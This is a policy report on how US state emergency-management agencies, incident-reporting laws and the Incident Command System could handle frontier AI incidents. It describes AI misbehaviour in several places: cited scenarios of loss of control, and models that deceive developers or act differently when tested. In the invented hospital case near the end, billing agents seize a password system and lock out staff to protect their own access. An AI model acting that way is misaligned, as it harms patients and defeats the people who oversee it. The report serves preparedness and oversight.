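# What emergency management institutions can and cannot do for frontier AI incidents

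## The steps between an AI incident and a public response

A frontier AI incident is an event in which one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models causes serious harm, or shows that it could, through misuse, theft or loss of control. California and Illinois require the companies that develop these models to report serious incidents to the state emergency management agency, which handles fires, floods and earthquakes. Emergency management has long-established practices, but AI incidents are new to it. Whether those practices suit AI incidents depends on what steps are needed from the first sign of trouble to the end of the response, and who can carry out each one.

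### Misuse, theft and loss of control

An AI model is a computer program that has learned its abilities from very large amounts of data. Its weights are the numbers that the learning process adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them has more or less the whole model. Producing them takes a great deal of computing and research, but a thief may be able to use them for a tiny fraction of the cost. An agent is an AI system that can act on its own, such as by running commands or changing files, while a plain chatbot only answers.

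*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes one hypothetical case each of misuse, theft and loss of control. In the misuse case, a company publishes a model's weights after adding safeguards against questions about biological weapons, and users get around the safeguards to develop a weapon. In the theft case, a US developer wants to pause work on a powerful model because its safeguards are not ready, but a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and continues the work anyway. In the loss-of-control case, a company hands more and more of its AI research to an AI system. Fewer and fewer researchers understand the experiments, earlier versions of the system have designed most of the checks on it, and it is too late to stop the system by the time anyone wants to.

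Those are worst cases, but loss of control can happen on any scale. In the plain sense, it means only that an AI system is acting outside the limits its developer set and the developer cannot promptly stop it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the policy institute RAND, collects news reports of smaller mishaps in which agents wiped companies' code, leaked sensitive information, or hacked other agents inside the same firm. Jackson expects damaging incidents to become routine, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that in complex systems with little slack, failures combine in ways nobody can foresee, so some accidents are inevitable whatever safety devices are in place. If that is right, an agency that collects AI incident reports should expect a steady flow of them, most of them minor.

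The work left for a government also depends on the kind of incident. An outbreak from an AI-designed pathogen would look much like any other outbreak to a hospital. Stolen model weights may cause no immediate harm, but the theft can't be undone, so Wasil and colleagues focus almost entirely on prevention for that case. Someone can still shut down a system that is escaping its developer's control if they notice early enough.

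### What emergency-management agencies do

An emergency-management agency is a public body that plans for disasters of every kind and coordinates the response to them. The federal one is the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and every state has its own. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (IEMA-OHS) receive the AI reports. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (2026), many state agencies coordinate other departments' emergency work rather than doing all of it themselves.

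In the United States, local responders go first, led by the mayor or a deputy. A town that runs out of people or equipment calls on its neighbours under mutual aid agreements, then on the state, where the governor leads. The federal government adds help when the governor asks for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to and Recovering from Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2020) mentions exceptions, including disasters on federal property and terrorist attacks, where the FBI leads the law enforcement side. Most emergencies do not lead to a declaration by a governor or the president. In fiscal year 2025, state and local authorities managed 28,469 incidents, while governors made 439 declarations of emergency or disaster, about one for every 65 incidents, and the president declared 61 major disasters.

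State agencies vary widely in size. The Congressional Research Service cites a survey that counted 22 full-time emergency management and homeland security employees in Wyoming and 1,878 in California. Illinois appropriated $700 million for its agency's operations in fiscal 2026, and New Mexico appropriated $390,000. Nationally, 1,191 of 8,612 full-time posts were vacant in 2025. A small state that copied the California or Illinois law would send AI reports to a much smaller staff. These headcounts don't measure how many employees in any state understand AI.

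The legal position changes when a governor declares an emergency. The declaration frees emergency money, state staff and equipment, and brings in special rules such as evacuation orders, bans on price gouging and quicker purchasing. It also lets the state use the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, under which all fifty states lend each other people and equipment. Through the compact, 15,146 people went on 541 missions between January 2024 and May 2025. Those sent are typically police, medical staff, search and rescue teams, public works crews and hazardous materials specialists, and the Congressional Research Service's list of professions does not include software engineers.

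An AI incident could probably qualify for a state of emergency declaration in California once people there were in danger. The State of California's *Government Code section 8558* defines a state of emergency as disaster or "extreme peril to the safety of persons and property within the state". The causes it lists include fire, flood and cyberterrorism, as well as "other conditions". The emergency must also be, or be likely to become, too big for a single county or city to handle. A blackout caused by a runaway AI agent would easily qualify, but it would be harder for a theft of model weights to qualify before anyone had been harmed.

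Once the governor has proclaimed an emergency, the *California Emergency Services Act* gives the governor's orders the force of law. The governor may suspend regulatory statutes and agency rules that would slow the response, and may commandeer private property or personnel, for which the state must pay. Whether these powers would let a governor stop a company's AI system is a separate legal question.

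FEMA's *How a Disaster Gets Declared* describes the two kinds of presidential declaration that provide federal help. The president can declare an "emergency" on any occasion that needs federal assistance, and doesn't need a governor's request if the main responsibility is federal. A "major disaster" declaration makes far more programmes available, but it requires a natural event, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause. An AI-driven cyberattack that shut down a city's hospitals could therefore be an emergency, but it could be a major disaster only if it caused a fire, flood or explosion. Aid for a single emergency is limited to $5 million, and the president must report to Congress if it exceeds that amount. The federal government usually pays 75%, and the state and others pay the remaining 25%.

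The president alone makes the decision, and states have found it hard to predict. News From The States' *FEMA is off the chopping block* (2026) cites a March 2026 Politico analysis, which found that President Trump had approved 89% of requests from Republican-led states and 23% from Democratic-led ones. An Associated Press analysis, covered in Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026), found that approvals were also taking longer. Craig Fugate, who ran FEMA under President Obama, doubts that the denials are simply political revenge. Many of the rejected requests concerned snow, which the administration does not want to pay for, and he had not seen it refuse aid for a catastrophic disaster. Either way, a governor planning for a moderate AI incident should not count on federal money.

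### From detection to review

The response to any emergency has seven steps: detection, notification, triage, coordination, control at the source, consequence management and review. These steps overlap, and an evacuation may well start before anyone has finished assessing how severe the emergency is. California's flood response is a useful comparison for AI incidents because the state has written down who does what.

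Detection means noticing that something is wrong. Instruments do most of this for rivers. Federal stream gauges take a reading every 15 minutes, and the National Weather Service uses the data to forecast floods and issue warnings (Sobieszczyk, 2022, *How USGS Gages Are Used in Flood Forecasting*). Anyone can see the readings online. AI has no comparable public monitoring system. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that detection relies on tests before release and on the developers' own monitoring afterwards, with limited outside checking. They add that a model may behave differently in a test than in use. If a model's weights are public, people can run and alter it with no one watching. In some cases, the first warning might come from an intelligence agency that learns of a planned theft or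 an employee who calls the government. Wasil and colleagues wanted officials to interview staff at the leading developers regularly, perhaps every month, because staff might notice a problem first.

Notification means telling the people who have to act. The California Department of Water Resources' *State-Federal Flood Operations Center Informational Sheet* (2022) says that when forecasts put a river above a height fixed in advance, staff at the centre in Sacramento telephone the local levee and emergency agencies. The levee agencies must then patrol around the clock for as long as the water stays at or above the monitoring height and any threat remains. The centre is a public body with no reason to understate the danger. In an AI incident, the first call would usually have to come from the developer, whose own product is the problem, and reporting laws exist to make sure the developer makes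 it. Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold, comparable to the river height, at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response.

The next step is triage, which means deciding from early and incomplete information whether a report is real, how serious it is and who must act. In a flood, Cal OES has expert help from the Department of Water Resources, whose staff check and analyse incoming data at the Flood Operations Center. If a levee looks doubtful, the centre sends a technical team from the department and the US Army Corps of Engineers to examine it. Whoever opens an AI report has to decide whether a developer's account of strange behaviour describes a fault in a test or the start of something dangerous, and the people best placed to explain the behaviour may all work for the developer. Wasil and colleagues proposed a government hotline with staff trained to recognise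 AI emergencies, which would give the people receiving reports some of that knowledge.

Emergency managers are experienced at getting many organisations to work to one plan. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) coordinates the emergency work of all state agencies and assigns them tasks when counties ask for help. Its *Guidelines for Coordinating Flood Emergency Operations* (1997) route requests from the levee agency to the city or county, then to a county-wide "operational area", then to the state's regional centre. Under the Incident Command System, several agencies can share command at the scene without giving up their own legal powers. Much of this would work in an AI incident too. But each level of the request route covers a geographic area, and an AI agent running on rented servers in three countries would not fall within any one county. The response would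 also involve different organisations, including the developer, cloud computing companies, cybersecurity agencies and perhaps foreign governments. Unlike repairing a levee, recovering stolen model weights might require negotiating with a foreign government.

Control at the source means stopping the cause of the harm. Nobody can stop rain, so the closest equivalent in a flood is to hold the water where it is. Reservoir operators adjust their releases, and the agency that maintains a levee usually directs the effort to save it, with most of the crews coming from the state fire department and the California Conservation Corps. The lead goes to whoever looks after the structure. Similarly, in an AI incident, the developer or the company whose computers run the model would have to halt it, cut its connections or lock up its weights. In their loss-of-control scenario, Wasil and colleagues wanted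 the federal government to have further development halted, the weights secured, and AI and national security experts brought together within 48 hours of the warning signs. However, Somani and colleagues warn that ordinary cybersecurity tools may not contain an AI system in such a case, and that containment may fail if the system has already gained control of significant resources.

Consequence management means limiting the harm to people and services, whatever the cause. In a flood, the sheriff's department handles evacuations, charities such as the Red Cross help with shelter and food, and utilities restore the power. AI changes this step least. If an AI-assisted attack took down part of the electricity grid, the same utilities, hospitals and sheriffs would respond, and most of their work would hardly depend on how the model worked. They would need to know whether the attack was over, though,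 because repairs to a grid don't last while the agent that broke it is still running.

The last step is a review to find out what went wrong and change the plans. In a hearing paper on floods and windstorms, the California State Assembly asked what the state had learned about warnings, evacuations and sheltering. Residents and local officials can answer much of that from what they saw. After an AI incident, much of the evidence would be in the developer's records, and a reviewer without access to them would have to rely on the developer's account.

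The response to an AI incident has seven steps: detection, notification, triage, coordination, control at the source, consequence management and review. It can fail at any of them. The developer may not notice the incident, or may report it late. The report may arrive within the hour and then wait a week for someone who understands it. Or the duty officer may read it correctly, call everyone on the list, and find that none of them can stop the model. An agency could be excellent at arranging shelters and still leave the report unread for that week, so whether its involvement would speed the response has to be judged separately for each step.

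## Which agencies receive frontier AI incident reports today

Three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws use most of California's wording, so all three define an incident the same way, but they set different recipients and deadlines for reports. As of December 2026, only California's reporting requirement is in force.

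### What developers have to report

All three laws apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report every "critical safety incident". The full text of SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, gives four kinds:

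1. Someone gets into a model's weights without permission, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

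A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human supervision; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

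Every category except deception requires actual harm. If a foreign government copied the weights of a leading model and nobody got hurt, these laws would not require the developer to report it. They probably wouldn't require a report either if an escaped agent destroyed $200 million of data without injuring anyone. One could argue that the second category applies, because it covers "harm" from a catastrophic risk without stating how much harm, but it would be odd to say that a risk of 50 deaths had materialised when nobody had died.

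California's legislature chose this limit deliberately. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists changes made to meet opponents' objections, including one that restricted certain categories to incidents that result in harm. New York's legislature also started with a wider text, which in 2025 covered unauthorised access and misuse, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Under the final laws, an agency will often learn of a theft or a loss of control only after someone has been injured. That may still leave time to organise hospitals and shelters, but it is late for anyone trying to stop the model before it causes harm. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, soon raised this problem in practice.

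Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only "large" ones, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, can be fined for failing to. A new company with billions in investment but little revenue could train a very capable model, fail to report an incident, and owe no fine under these laws.

### California

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The law doesn't name Cal OES as that authority.

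Legislative staff did not expect the Cal OES report to work as an emergency call. The Assembly committee gave the example of a developer that finds its model has helped someone make a bioweapon. The developer would call law enforcement, which the committee thought "better equipped to respond swiftly and effectively in ways OES may not be", and would still have 15 days to report to Cal OES. So in the most urgent cases, the state's emergency managers could hear two weeks after the police, unless the police or the developer called them sooner.

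The reporting form must ask for four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement of what happened
- whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model

A developer could answer all four in half a page. The law doesn't require it to say whether the incident is still going on, what it has done to contain the incident, or whom to call. These omissions are serious for triage because the reader most needs to know whether the danger is over. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

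Developers and members of the public file reports through a secure online portal. The Cal OES web page that links to it, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is part of Cal OES. Reports may therefore go to cybersecurity staff rather than to people who plan for floods. However, the portal's location is weak evidence about who reads the reports, and hacking is only one of the things that can go wrong with an AI model.

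Cal OES also receives information about danger before an incident, which no other part of the law provides. Large developers must send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This matters because a company may use a model for months before releasing it, and the public risk reports that SB 53 requires cover only released models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. An official who read them carefully would have some idea of which models worried their developers.

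Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES must limit access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need for the information. From 2027, it must also give the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. That report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

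Cal OES has to review each report, but SB 53 sets no deadline or standard for the review. Cal OES may share the report with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but doesn't have to. Before sharing it, Cal OES must "strongly" consider the risks to matters such as trade secrets and national security. SB 53 doesn't allow Cal OES to question the developer, demand its records, inspect its computers or order it to halt a model. Cal OES also can't fine a developer for reporting late. Only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty, by suing for up to $1 million per violation.

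Legislators chose Cal OES late in the process. In July 2025, the bill still directed incident reports to the Attorney General, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Amendments in early September redirected them to Cal OES, a few weeks before the governor signed the bill. The committee's later discussion of incident reporting describes the new arrangement but gives no reason for the change, so the choice is weak evidence that legislators had a considered view of emergency management's role.

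### Illinois

In February 2026, the Illinois bill *SB3312* proposed sending incident reports to IEMA-OHS, the state's emergency management agency, while a rival bill, *HB4799*, proposed sending them to the Attorney General. SB 315, the bill that became law, names both as recipients. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. If an engineer found records on Monday morning suggesting that an escaped agent had caused a hospital failure in which patients died, the developer would have to report to Illinois by Thursday morning, even if its investigation had barely begun. In California, the developer would have 15 days from "discovering" the incident, and it could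 argue that it had discovered nothing until the investigation was finished.

Like California, Illinois requires developers to report imminent danger within 24 hours and lets them choose which authority to tell. IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General must both review developers' reports, and either may forward them. As in California, the law gives no one the power to investigate an incident or stop a model.

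The law gives IEMA-OHS some practical help. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with it every year, naming a main contact and two backups who will answer government inquiries. A duty officer with a puzzling report would have three people to call, although the law sets no deadline for them to respond. IEMA-OHS must also charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. The fee could presumably pay for AI specialists, if the agency counts them as part of that cost. SB 53 has no such fee.

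Illinois is also the only one of the three states to require independent audits. An outside auditor must check every year whether each large developer has complied with the law's safety and transparency rules. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier AI safety, but the law has no similar requirement for the IEMA-OHS staff who review incident reports. The agency receives a redacted copy of each audit, which could give it useful background on a company, but it won't learn much about a new crisis from an annual compliance check.

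### New York

New York is the only state that chose an emergency agency to receive incident reports and then dropped it. Under the text the legislature passed in June 2025, developers would have reported incidents within 72 hours to the Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains. The division could also have seen developers' unredacted safety plans and would have received summaries of independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

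Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the negotiation that followed. Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the duty to report an incident that the developer only reasonably believes has happened, but not a duty to report imminent threats. Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, and she signed the rewrite in March 2026.

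The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, directs reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. It does not mention the emergency division. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes the new arrangement to a wish to align with California. That can't be the whole explanation, since a faithful copy of California's law would have kept an emergency agency as the recipient. State officials said the choice built on the department's existing work, according to the local news report *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025). Since 2017, the department has required financial companies to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, so it has some experience with similar work.

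*Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsor's announcement on the New York State Senate's website, praises the RAISE Act's dedicated office, which is funded by fees on developers and can enforce the law and issue rules. Those rules could require developers to provide more information after an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). SB 53 does not give Cal OES the power to issue such rules.

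None of these accounts mentions doubts that emergency managers could understand an AI report, so New York's change of mind is poor evidence that they can't. It is better evidence that the state came to see incident reporting as part of supervising companies. A small edit to the law's opening findings also supports this reading. In California's version, reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge, while New York's version has only "monitor effectively". These findings give agencies no powers, and the edit may mean little, but it is consistent with leaving emergency agencies out of the law.

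Sending reports to the new office could slow a response, because the office decides whether to pass them on to other parts of government. The law suggests that it consider the severity of the incident, any continuing risk and the need for coordination. The emergency division could have a report within the hour if the office judges these correctly, but may never see it otherwise. The 24-hour duty to alert an appropriate authority still applies when lives are in imminent danger, as it does in the other two states.

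### When the duties begin

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

Illinois's frontier AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its section on incident reporting has no later date, so developers must report incidents to the state from that day, a year before the first audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) instead lists incident reporting among the duties that begin on 1 January 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says that many of the substantive obligations begin in 2028.

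New York's duty starts on the same day, 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The confusion there arises because the 2026 rewrite repealed the 2025 text and changed the effective date. Summaries can lag behind such changes. In July 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still described New York's law as having a threshold of 100 people and a test based on $100 million of computing costs. The final text has a threshold of 50 people and no cost test.

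### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, a specialist regulator inside the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

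The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply, turns "undue delay" into a number of days. The count runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
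- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Developers must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their reports must cover the chain of events, what they have done about it and what they recommend the authorities do. The code requires developers to report a theft of weights within five days even if it injures nobody, while the three state laws don't require them to report such a theft at all. But the code gives developers longer to report a death than Illinois or New York does. The AI Office isn't an emergency service either. A separate department of the Commission coordinates disaster response, and the code doesn't require developers to notify it.

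| | California | Illinois | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES | IEMA-OHS and the Attorney General | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, by type of harm |
| Clock starts | Discovery | Reasonable belief | Determination or reasonable belief | Learning of the model's involvement |
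| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same as California | Same as California | No separate deadline in the code |
| Trigger | Four-part definition; three parts need actual harm | Same as California | Same as California | Serious harm, or a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient's powers | Review and forward reports | Review and forward reports; charge fees; receive redacted audits | Review and forward reports; charge fees; write rules | Demand information, test models, restrict their sale |
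| Maximum fine for failing to report | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

### No federal equivalent

No US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents of this kind. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president should pass a similar law but had been unwilling to, the Springfield Business Journal reported. The Trump administration opposes separate state laws and wants a single federal one.

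If a federal reporting rule at least as strict as their own comes into force, California, Illinois and New York can each accept compliance with it instead. Illinois would also require the federal rule to mandate independent audits. In California and Illinois, the federal rule need not make developers report to the state, so Cal OES and IEMA-OHS could have to rely on the federal government to pass on incident reports. New York's law avoids this by requiring developers to send its office a copy of each federal report at the same time.

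## How the Incident Command System works

An emergency-management agency that acted on an AI incident report would almost certainly organise the response under the Incident Command System (ICS). ICS is the standard US system for coordinating responders from several agencies under common objectives and a defined chain of command. Firefighters designed it, and many of its assumptions about emergencies come from fires.

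### From wildfires to every kind of disaster

In 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people, destroyed 700 structures and burned more than half a million acres in 13 days. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, the fire agencies cooperated as well as they could, but communication and coordination problems hampered them. The US Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* lists more specific faults: too many people reported to one supervisor, and different agencies had different structures.

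Congress funded the Forest Service in 1971 to design a better system. The resulting programme, FIRESCOPE (Firefighting Resources of California Organized for Potential Emergencies), produced ICS. Cal OES's *The History of FIRESCOPE in California* counts Cal OES among the founders. The agency now receives California's AI reports and would use ICS to respond to them.

An all-hazards version followed in 1982. After a presidential directive in 2003, FEMA published the National Incident Management System (NIMS), which contains ICS along with rules for emergency operations centres and public information. The Department of Homeland Security then required every level of government to use it, according to the IBM Center for the Business of Government's *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises*. FEMA's *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System* states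 that NIMS applies to all incidents "regardless of cause", from traffic accidents to major disasters. That scope formally includes incidents caused by a runaway AI agent.

### Who does what

FEMA's *Incident Command System (ICS) Training Reference Guide* (2023) divides the work of any response into five functions:

- Command sets the objectives and answers for the whole response.
- Operations carries out the work in the field.
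- Planning gathers information, tracks people and equipment, and writes the plan.
- Logistics supplies the responders with equipment, transport, food and medical care.
- Finance and administration handles contracts, hours and costs.

The heads of the last four functions make up the general staff. The commander also has a smaller command staff: a public information officer, a safety officer who can stop unsafe work immediately, and a liaison officer who deals with organisations not represented in command. If nobody fills a post, the next supervisor up does the job, so a fire captain at a kitchen fire performs all five functions. About 95% of incidents need no more than a commander and a few crews or pieces of equipment.

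In a large incident, the commander manages the responding organisation and leaves the hazard itself to others. This is the best answer in the doctrine to the worry that emergency managers don't understand AI. The commander at a chemical spill doesn't have to be the best chemist there. But the commander still chooses the objectives, and one who misunderstands the hazard can choose the wrong ones, even if the response is well organised.

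Each supervisor should have about five subordinates. FEMA's *NIMS Management* gives a range of three to seven, and FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristics* stresses that the one-to-five ratio is only a guideline. At that ratio, 125 responders need 25 supervisors, who report to five higher-level supervisors, who report to the commander. ICS can grow to almost any size this way, but messages have to pass through more layers as it grows.

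Two of the rules have similar names. Unity of command means that each responder takes orders from only one supervisor. Unified command means that several organisations do the commander's job together, each keeping its own legal powers. They agree on one set of objectives and direct one operations chief, and none of them outranks the others. In FEMA's example, an oil tanker hits a pier, and the Coast Guard, the state's environmental department, the city and the ship's owner could all share command. The owner is included as the "responsible party", so a private company can be part of a unified command. Agencies with less at stake work through the liaison officer, because a command with 20 members would struggle to make decisions.

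ICS creates no legal powers. A commander usually gets authority from an official with jurisdiction, sometimes through a letter that sets limits on time, money and tactics. The members of a unified command can't lawfully order a developer to halt a model unless at least one of them already had the power to do so.

Command can also pass to someone else, for example because the first commander is tired or has never handled a similar incident. The outgoing commander assesses the situation with the replacement and briefs them from a standard form covering the objectives, the people working on the incident and the main concerns. They agree on a time for the handover and tell everyone else. An AI incident might need several handovers as it grew from an IT fault into a threat to patients, and each outgoing commander would have to convey the technical details accurately in the briefing.

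### Experts, investigators and the operations centre

Outside experts join the response as technical specialists. FEMA sets no particular qualifications for them, since they mostly do their everyday jobs. Its examples include epidemiologists, toxicologists, structural engineers and fire behaviour specialists. They don't include AI experts, but a commander could call one in under the existing rules. A single specialist who is needed briefly usually joins the Planning Section's situation unit, which tracks the incident and forecasts how it will develop. A larger group may get its own unit. Specialists who advise the commander directly are called "command advisors" and have no authority to direct anyone.

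When the cause of an incident is unclear or may be a crime, the commander can add a sixth function, intelligence and investigations. Its staff preserve evidence, look for whoever is responsible, and try to find the cause of an ongoing incident so that responders can control it. FEMA lists cyber incidents as one use. The function can be part of Planning, Operations or the command staff, or be its own section. In an AI incident it would probably matter from the first hour, since responders may not know whether a criminal is using a model or a model has escaped its developer's control.

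All of this describes command in the field. An emergency operations centre is away from the scene, and staff from many agencies work there to gather information, find people and supplies, and keep elected officials informed. The centre doesn't usually command anybody, but it may run the shelters during a hurricane, or direct the crews in a snowstorm when nobody has set up a field command. If two commanders want the same scarce equipment, a group of senior officials decides who gets it.

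State agencies like Cal OES and IEMA-OHS do much of their work through such centres. A report of an AI incident would therefore reach people who normally support a commander somewhere else, but the incident may have no commander in its first hours.

### Five types of incident

FEMA sorts incidents into five types, with Type 5 the simplest. The type helps officials decide how large an organisation to build and how experienced a team to request. Choosing the type is partly a matter of judgement, and the table shows only some of the indicators.

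| Type | Time needed to meet objectives | Effect on people nearby | How long the effects last | Is the original cause still present? | Chance of getting worse or spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 to 2 hours | Minimal | Minimal | No | None |
| 4 | Several hours to a day | Limited | Up to a day | No | Low to none |
| 3 | At least a day | Moderate | Several days to over a week | Possibly | Medium |
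| 2 | Several days | Significant | Several days to two weeks | Possibly | High |
| 1 | Many operational periods | Significant | Two weeks to over a month | Yes | High |

An emergency manager could fill in the middle columns for an AI incident by calling hospitals and power companies. Those calls would not be enough to fill in the last two columns, which cover whether the cause is still present and whether it will spread, because both depend on what the AI system is doing. Two incidents that look identical from a hospital ward could therefore be a Type 4 and a Type 2.

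### Planning in operational periods

ICS divides a response into operational periods. Each has its own incident action plan, which lists the objectives, the tactics and who is doing what. Periods usually last 12 or 24 hours, but they can run for days in a slow recovery, or for as little as four hours in FEMA's example of a hazardous materials incident.

While crews carry out one plan, the staff write the next. Command reviews its objectives and, if they have changed, discusses them with the section chiefs. The operations chief asks field supervisors how things are going, drafts tactics, and goes through the draft at a tactics meeting with the logistics chief, the safety officer and others. At a planning meeting, typically one to four hours later, each section confirms that it can support the plan. Command approves it, and supervisors receive it at a briefing as the new period starts.

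FEMA wants objectives that are specific, measurable and realistic. "Minimize damage to historic structures" doesn't qualify, because people will disagree about what counts as minimal. FEMA also prefers objectives that give early warning of failure. "Keep the fire from crossing this firebreak" is a better objective than "keep the fire from burning the lodge", because if the fire crosses the firebreak, responders still have time to protect the lodge.

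### An invented case: agents in a hospital network

Suppose a billing company uses AI agents, built on a large developer's model, to chase unpaid invoices. The agents have limited access to the computers of a network of six hospitals across two counties. At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, the agents run into a file they can't open. They get into the system that manages staff passwords and start locking out employees to protect their own access. Nurses lose access to patient records, laboratories can't send results, and the electronic medicine cabinets stop opening. Nobody has been harmed yet, so the developer may not have to report the incident to any state.

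A night administrator at the largest hospital takes command at first. By 4 a.m. all six hospitals are in trouble and the counties are redirecting ambulances. At 5:30 the administrator briefs a larger team and hands over command. Half an hour later, a unified command holds its first meeting, in private, with four members:

- the hospital network's chief operating officer, who is responsible for the patients and owns the computers
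- the larger county's director of emergency medical services, acting for both counties, who controls where ambulances go
- an FBI agent, since this may be a computer crime
- an executive from the developer with the authority to halt the model

The developer has the weakest claim to a seat. A law or ordinance can give a tanker's owner a defined responsibility for a spill, but none of the three state AI laws gives a developer an equivalent role in a response. The other members would have to invite the executive, who could decline. The state emergency agency has no seat. Instead, it runs the state operations centre, which finds extra pharmacists, couriers to carry laboratory results by hand, and beds in hospitals farther away.

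The four members choose an operations chief from the county's emergency medical service. Under the chief they set up a medical branch and a systems branch, because a chief who spends the morning moving patients can't also supervise a search through servers. For the first period, from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., they agree on four objectives:

1. Keep at least four of the six emergency departments open to ambulances all day by running them on paper records.
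2. By 11 a.m., move every intensive-care patient whose treatment depends on a locked system that staff can't work by hand.
3. By 10 a.m., prevent the agents from reaching any more hospitals or clinics by cutting the links between sites.
4. By noon, establish whether any agent is still active on the network.

The third works like the firebreak. If an agent appears beyond a cut link, command knows that containment has failed without waiting for another clinic to lose its medicines.

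The developer lends eight engineers. One advises the unified command. Two join the situation unit to forecast what the agents might try next, as a fire behaviour specialist does for a fire. The other five work in the systems branch with the hospitals' IT staff. Under unity of command, those five take orders from their group's supervisor, a hospital employee, and not from their manager at the company. This arrangement may feel strange to them, so it would be better to explain it before they start.

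The people who can shut off the model remain at the developer's offices and answer to their own managers. Responders using ICS can reach them only through the executive in command. Control at the source therefore depends on that one executive, while dozens of trained people work on consequence management.

At 9 a.m. the hospitals and the FBI disagree about what to do with the infected servers. The hospitals want to wipe and restore them, but the FBI, which is leading an intelligence and investigations section, wants to copy them first as evidence. In a less organised response, a technician might already have wiped them. The unified command decides that the FBI will copy two servers and the hospitals will wipe the rest. The developer's engineers are the quickest at working out what the agents did, but they are investigating their employer's product, so the investigations section brings in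 an outside specialist to check their account.

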